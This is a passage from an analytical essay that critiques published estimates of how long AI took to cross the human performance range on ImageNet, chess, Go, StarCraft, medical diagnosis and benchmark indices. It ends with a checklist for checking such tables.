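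AlexNet's result dates from 30 September 2012, so the traversal took about two years and four months if ensembles count at the upper end of the human range, or three years and two months if only single models count there. AlexNet's contest entry also averaged several networks, so a strict single-model rule should apply at both ends of the range.

The month is the same whether validation or test error is used. Also in February 2015, a Google team reported an ensemble with an error of 4.9% on the validation set and 4.82% on the test set, both below 5.1%.

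Popular accounts often skip the February results. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, names ResNet as the first system to beat the human figure. ResNet was the first contest winner to do so, but anyone who builds a record history from winners alone will miss results published between contests and so date this crossing ten months late.

The February score of 4.94% was also only 0.16 points better than Karpathy's 5.1%, which is well inside the uncertainty about his error rate. ResNet's 3.57% in December was the first of these scores to fall clearly outside that uncertainty. A cautious researcher could therefore reasonably choose December, even while accepting ensembles.

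### What the databases give as the human level

The text of Eckersley and Nasser's notebook doesn't state a human figure for ImageNet. The file data/vision.py may contain one, but the notebook has only one target per benchmark, so it could not have included both the volunteers' 19% and Karpathy's 5.1%.

The first edition of the AI Index used a human error rate of about 5%. The 2019 edition dates the crossing to 2015 and adds a footnote cautioning that the human figure comes from a single person who labelled images and is not representative of how a large population would do. Later users often leave out this caution.

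The same edition's main ImageNet graph can't be compared with that figure because it plots top-1 accuracy, while Karpathy had five guesses. The top-5 graph is in the appendix. The series that Our World in Data took from Papers with Code is also top-1. The best top-1 accuracy was still just under 90% in 2020, so anyone who compared it with Karpathy's 94.9% would conclude that AI had not yet reached the human level, five years after it did so on the top-5 metric.

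Work on ImageNet's offshoots still commonly relies on one person's judgement. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures, have a wrong label. For the pictures that don't come from ImageNet, the estimate depends on one adult volunteer's judgement, which the paper names as a limitation.

### A later crossing with a stricter metric

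Allowing five guesses per image makes some of the task too easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can guess all five and is guaranteed to be correct. With only one guess, some images are too hard, because a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug, and only one of these is the official label.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tried to fix both problems. They reviewed about 40,000 images and recorded every correct label for each. A person or system made one guess per image, which counted as correct if it matched any of those labels. For a typical model, this multi-label accuracy was 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy and 8.9 points higher than top-1.

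Five of the researchers served as the human group. They trained on 3,000 images, wrote a 400-page labelling guide and got help from a dog-show judge. While labelling, they could look at 100 example pictures per category, compared with Karpathy's 13. Their scores on 1,000 images from the original validation set were 91.9%, 94.7%, 95.7%, 96.2% and 97.3%. The best AI model in the comparison scored 95.5%, ahead of two of the five people.

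On this metric, the models of early 2015 were 3 to 9 points behind the five people, although He and colleagues had just reported passing the human level. Shankar and colleagues judged only the newest models, from 2020, to be on a par with their best labeller. That judgement is generous, because an image-by-image comparison found a significant difference in the labeller's favour.

By 2022 the best models had probably caught up. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) put the best models' multi-label accuracy at 97% or more. They checked the remaining supposed mistakes by hand and found that nearly half were not mistakes. If H is the best of these five people and the metric is multi-label accuracy, the upper crossing moves from 2015 to somewhere between 2020 and 2022.

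Errors in the official labels help explain why the metric matters so much. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimate that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only about 5 wrong labels in Karpathy's 1,500 images, or 0.3%, but they examined only the images that Karpathy or GoogLeNet had missed, so they would not have noticed a wrong label that both had included among their five guesses. SENet's 2.25% error is lower than the estimated share of wrong labels, which suggests that systems are sometimes marked correct for reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

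The human lead was larger on new images. Shankar and colleagues also used 1,000 images from ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by closely following the original method. All five people scored within one percentage point of their scores on the original images. The best model dropped from 95.5% to 89.6%, below the lowest human score of 91.1%. On these images, AI had not reached any of the five people's scores by 2020.

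These results don't give a second traversal time, because no untrained people took the test under the multi-label rule. AI Impacts' volunteers had five guesses per image, and their scores can't be converted without knowing which guess they would have put first. A researcher who wants the longer traversal would need to test untrained people again with one guess per image, then rescore the models from around 2012 on the same images.

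## Judging published compilations that use these sources

AI Impacts took no numbers from the four databases for its ImageNet calculation, and hardly any for the five other tasks it covered between 2018 and 2020: chess, Go, English draughts (checkers), the video game StarCraft, and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. Those five calculations each have a start date and an end date. Of the ten dates, only the end date for chess comes from records that one of the databases also holds, the Swedish rating list that EFF copied into its notebook.

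| Task | Start date and its basis | End date and its basis | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, a graph without sources | 2006, rating list and Wikipedia | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987, informed guesses | 2017, Wikipedia | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | About 1956 or before 1961, mostly Wikipedia | 1994, Wikipedia | About 38 or over 33 years |
| StarCraft | 1998, private discussions | 2018, the developer's report of a match | About 21 years |
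| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, first known algorithm | 2016, research papers | About 10 years |

### Chess and Go

Katja Grace has given two figures for chess. The first, four decades, is in the 2015 post. Grace read it off a graph that L. Stephen Coles published in 2002 but had apparently drawn before 1993, so the last part of the graph was a forecast.

The second figure, about 49 years, is in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Here L is a beginner's Elo rating of 800. Grace took the start date from an unsourced graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a machine at that level in 1957. Coles's graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. Grace preferred Moravec's later date partly to avoid making the human range look too wide.

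The end date is 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 on the Swedish list. The highest human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2851, and the highest ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Grace didn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory because winning one match doesn't show that a program has the higher rating. With 1997 as the end date, the traversal time would be 40 years, close to the 2015 figure. With Coles's start date and Rybka's end date, it would be 56 years.

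The end date would also change if the Swedish ratings were not comparable to human ones. If the list rated programs 142 points too low, Chess Tiger 14.0 had already matched Kasparov by the end of 2001, and the traversal took 44 years.

The chess ratings in EFF's notebook begin in 1984, too late to confirm the start date, but they show that a program first reached 1800, the level of a good club player, at the end of 1985. AI therefore took about 28 years to get from beginner to club player and 21 more to pass the best human. Starting the human range at club level gives less than half of Grace's figure from the same history.

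For Go, the end date is the stronger of the two. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Grace again didn't want to rely on a single match, so AI Impacts added a comparison from October, when a newer version beat the May version in 89 out of 100 games, or odds of about 8 to 1. If such odds multiply, as the Elo system assumes, the newer version would have a 50% chance of beating Ke Jie even if the May version could beat him only 11% of the time. The May version had just won its match against him, so its real chances were almost certainly higher.

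The start date comes from guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki. Fotland warned that the early data was poor because programs rarely played in tournaments. According to these guesses, programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Since Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, the traversal must have taken between 30 and 49 years. The first edition of the AI Index lists Go under 2016, which would lower both limits by a year.

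### Draughts, StarCraft and eye disease

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia, where Grace found several discrepancies. It uses a start date of about 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television. Grace cites a reported rise in IBM's share price as evidence of the program's skill, but calls this evidence weak. A footnote quotes better evidence from a history of computer draughts, which says that Samuel's program could easily beat novices.

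Grace's more cautious start date differs slightly between the text and the table. The text says the program was definitely past beginner level by 1962, when it beat a player of uncertain strength, but the table has "<1961". Using 1962 makes the minimum traversal time 32 years instead of 33.

At the upper end, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 before he withdrew because of illness. Tinsley was far stronger than any other player, so the end date would probably be earlier if H were the second-best player in the world.

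*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years, although its dates, 1998 and 2018, are 20 years apart. AI Impacts (2020) gives "about twenty" in its list of that month's results. Readers can't check the start date because it rests on private discussions with people who write StarCraft programs. These people thought that a program could beat a recent learner from the time StarCraft: Brood War came out in 1998. The end date comes from the sequel, StarCraft II, at which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional called MaNa. A traversal for StarCraft II alone can't have started before that game's release.

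The table's label for the end date, "superhuman", is also too strong. MaNa was about 13th in that year's championship standings, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, claims only that AlphaStar played at a high professional level. Even that claim depends on the rules. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any person could, and Korzekwa mostly agrees. If the rules held AI to human speed, the crossing might be later than 2018.

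*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) reports that AI took about ten years to get from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates it gives, 1996 and late 2016, are twenty years apart.

The metric is also a problem, because diagnostic performance has two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

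| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 eye specialists | 82% | 95% |
| First algorithm, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Google's algorithm, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The first algorithm already had higher sensitivity than the specialists, but twenty years later Google's still had slightly lower specificity. Johnson dismissed the systems in between because none beat the experts on both metrics, but these Google scores don't meet that standard either. Google's algorithm can trade one metric for the other, so it might meet the standard at a different setting. Johnson's main evidence is a graph that shows Google's algorithm level with eight specialists across a range of settings.

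Whichever end date is right, this isn't a traversal time, because Johnson has no score for people without specialist training and the start date is when the first algorithm appeared.

Before generalising from these pages, a reader should check which ones the index includes. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* (2022) lists all five of these tasks but omits ImageNet, which had the shortest traversal time, at three years. Anyone relying on the index will conclude that AI always takes a decade or more to cross the human range.

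### Why Ellis turned away from durations

Asher Ellis's *AI Performance on Human Tasks* started from a question that AI Impacts had suggested and used its table format. Ellis had no scores for weaker human players, and also found that people and machines sometimes differed in kind and could not be placed on a single scale. The paper therefore mostly compares their strengths and kinds of error. It still has a table of durations for each of its five tasks, and a reader could easily copy the durations without noticing how little evidence supports some of them.

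| Task | Range | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker (limit Texas hold 'em) | Above average to superhuman | 1997 to 2015 | 18 years |
| Summarising text | Beginner to average | 2005 to 2019 | 14 years |
| Making pictures | Above average to superhuman | 2014 to 2021 | 7 years |
| Handling objects | First attempt to beginner | Before 1972 to unknown | Unknown |

The fifth task is ImageNet, the only one with scores for AI and a person on a common metric.

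The poker figure could be much shorter or longer. Its end date is that of Cepheus, a program that no opponent can expect to beat over time, which is a higher standard than the best human player. Polaris, from 2007, was the first program to beat a group of professionals by a statistically significant margin. Using Polaris as the end point reduces the time from 18 years to 10. The start date is that of Loki, which played "better than average". But an earlier program, ORAC, reportedly beat professionals in private tests in 1983, before mostly losing to champions the next year. If ORAC was already above average, the range began at least 14 years earlier.

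For summarising text, the two levels come from different tasks, because the 2005 program picked out important sentences from a document while the 2019 program wrote new ones. For pictures, there are no human scores. Ellis calls DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, superhuman, but also writes that AI is hard to compare with people here because no art comes from AI alone.

### The chart of benchmarks against human performance

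One chart has probably reached more readers than all of these pages combined. Douwe Kiela and colleagues drew the first version in 2021 to show how quickly AI was overtaking people on benchmarks, and updated it in 2023 in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post on Contextual AI's company blog. Henshall (2023) included it in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, published in TIME that August, and Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) offers an interactive copy. All three publications use the same dataset. Kiela and colleagues found many of the results through Papers with Code, so the chart may share that site's gaps and dating errors.

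The chart puts every benchmark on one scale with this formula:

position = (AI score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best AI result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. It is always set to −1, and the human score to 0. Our World in Data multiplies the scale by 100, so its lines start at −100. The AI Index's chart instead divides each score by the human baseline and has no fixed starting point.

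ImageNet is an example of what the scale leaves out. If the starting score is the 2010 contest winner's top-5 accuracy of 71.8% and the human score is Karpathy's 94.9%, the gap is 23.1 points. The same formula can be applied to the score of AI Impacts' median untrained volunteer, who isn't on the chart.

| Date | System or person | Top-5 accuracy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 71.8% | −1.00 |
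| | Median untrained volunteer | 81% | −0.60 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 83.6% | −0.49 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 93.3% | −0.07 |
| | Karpathy | 94.9% | 0 |
| February 2015 | Microsoft's ensemble | 95.06% | +0.01 |

The line takes about five years to rise from −1 to 0. For the first two of those years, AI was below the level of an untrained person. It entered the human range in 2012, at −0.60, so the traversal took about three years.

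On MMLU the error is in the opposite direction. The best AI score in the original paper was 48.9% and the human figure is 89.8%, so crowd workers, at 34.5%, would be at −1.35 on the chart. AI had already passed crowd workers before the line begins, so the chart omits the start of the traversal.

The chart measures the time from a benchmark's release until AI reaches one human level. This time depends heavily on when researchers released the benchmark and how hard they made it. According to Contextual AI, AI reached the top of GLUE within a year and the top of its successor, SuperGLUE, even sooner, which prompted researchers to build much harder tests.

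The slopes depend on the size of the starting gap. One percentage point moves the ImageNet line by 0.043 and the MMLU line by 0.024, because MMLU started further from its human level. Comparing the slopes therefore shows which system closed a larger share of its starting gap per year, but not which gained more points.

Anyone rebuilding the chart should convert error rates to accuracies first, because the raw error rates would put ImageNet's starting point at +1, on the wrong side of the human line.

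Our World in Data labels the 12 benchmarks as abilities. MNIST becomes "handwriting recognition", and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, becomes "code generation". If the code generation line crosses zero, AI has matched a human figure on those problems, but this doesn't show that it could write software as well as a programmer. The data ends in 2023, so if a line stops below zero, AI may have reached the human level since, as it has on MMLU.

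### Human groups on Epoch AI's index

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (March 2026) took a more ambitious approach and placed people on the scale that Epoch AI uses for models. It added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if they were models. Each group had scores on a few benchmarks, taken from published human baselines, and the fitting method estimated its ability in the same way as for GPT-4 or GPT-5.

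The table shows the result. ScienceQA contains school science questions, PRBench Finance contains professional finance tasks, and GeoBench tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken.

| Group | Ability | Human scores behind it | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% | February 2024 |
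| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | None given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% | October 2027 (forecast) |

Taken at face value, AI went from average human to domain expert in two years and five months. The lab admits that the data is thin, with two to four scores for most groups. Several of those scores also don't measure what the table needs:

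- The skilled generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it says little about their ability.
- The 79.6% on PRBench Finance is how often experts agreed with each other, which isn't a score on the test.
- The two students' MATH scores cover problems of all levels. As the sources column in General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's table shows, the lab entered them as scores on Level 5, the hardest problems, where both students would probably have done worse.

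The crossing dates come from a straight line through the scores of the three best models at any time, so they aren't the dates when a particular model first reached a level. In Ho and colleagues' original fit, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60, slightly above the skilled generalists' 1.54, and it came out in March 2023, eleven months before the reported crossing. The two fits differ a little, so this is only weak evidence that using the first model to reach the level would give an earlier date.

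Because the trend is a straight line, each date follows almost directly from the group's ability. The trend rises by about 0.07 a month, so an error of 0.1 in a group's ability moves its date by about six weeks. The forecast for top performers is very sensitive to such errors. If their ability were 3.5 instead of 4.5, AI would have caught up around August 2026. The lab's 95% range, from May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out this uncertainty.

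The order of the groups also depends on which tests the lab kept. It removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including the common-sense test HellaSwag, because they were easy for people but hard for AI. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests and experts had mostly taken the hard scientific ones, so ordinary people got high ability estimates for doing well on tests that were hard for AI. The lab then tried filling in perfect scores for experts on tests where ordinary people scored over 90%. This moved most expert groups back above the average human, whose estimated ability still looked too high.

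A reader commented that the claims couldn't be true, since average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The reader added that the group names obscured a simpler finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The lab replied that it had never claimed AI could replace these people, only that real experts had taken the tests and done worse than leading models. The reader is right about the names, because "crossed the domain expert level" suggests far more than a higher score on GPQA Diamond and MMLU. The lab's reply is not quite accurate, because no experts took MMLU to produce the 89.8% figure.

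By the end of August 2026 the lab had built a second version that covers four abilities instead of one: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long computer-based tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version has far more human baselines. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it includes both an average human score (67.7%) and a best human score (94.4%), which could serve as L and H in an ordinary traversal calculation.

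Even so, the data covers only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. That was too little for the method to produce a single answer, so the lab had to assume, for example, that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. Because the ranking of those groups is partly assumed, it can't count as a finding.

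With these assumptions, four of the method's ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. According to those six, AI has probably passed average humans in abstract reasoning and will reach top performers in mid-2028. According to the other four, AI is still below average humans.

The results have changed a lot since March. In the new version, AI had passed every human group on scientific knowledge by August 2026, over a year before the first version's forecast for top performers. This is partly because the lab moved people between groups. It moved the mathematics gold medallist from top performer to domain expert, and MMLU's 89.8% from domain experts to a new group of high-school students. The new version also puts every model since 2023 above the human groups on scientific knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the raw scores, since GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond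 in 2023 and the experts scored 81.2%.

Another analysis from the lab, *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions*, avoids the shifting scores of Epoch AI's index by using a fixed set of questions that an AI model has rated for difficulty in 18 respects. Its two human levels are those of a middling and a good student aged 13 or 14, based on 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test. Both levels therefore come from the same test and age group, which is rare. AI passed the good student's level between mid-2023 and mid-2024, but the range between the two students ends far below expert level.

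The deeper difficulty is deciding whom a human score represents. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that any claim about "human level" depends on the benchmark and on the people tested, who are often chosen because they were easy to recruit. They want to measure each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a scale with base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample that represents the world's population, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from school tests and similar data. The lab used some of their data but considered this extrapolation too fragile to rely on.

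### A checklist for any table of traversal times

1. Look for the low human level. If the clock starts at a benchmark's release or at the first AI system, the figure isn't a traversal time.
2. Subtract the dates yourself, and keep any "before" or "at least" attached to them.
3. Check that both human levels and all the AI scores use the same metric on the same version of the test or game.
4. Trace each human level to the people behind it. The reporting checklist in *Position* helps with this.
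5. Trace each date to the first document that reported it.
6. Ask what the crossing date marks: an announcement, a release, a single match or a point on a fitted line.
7. Replace each human level and date with the next most reasonable choice and recalculate. If the answer changes from 18 years to 10, report both.
8. Check when the data ends and which tasks the compiler left out.
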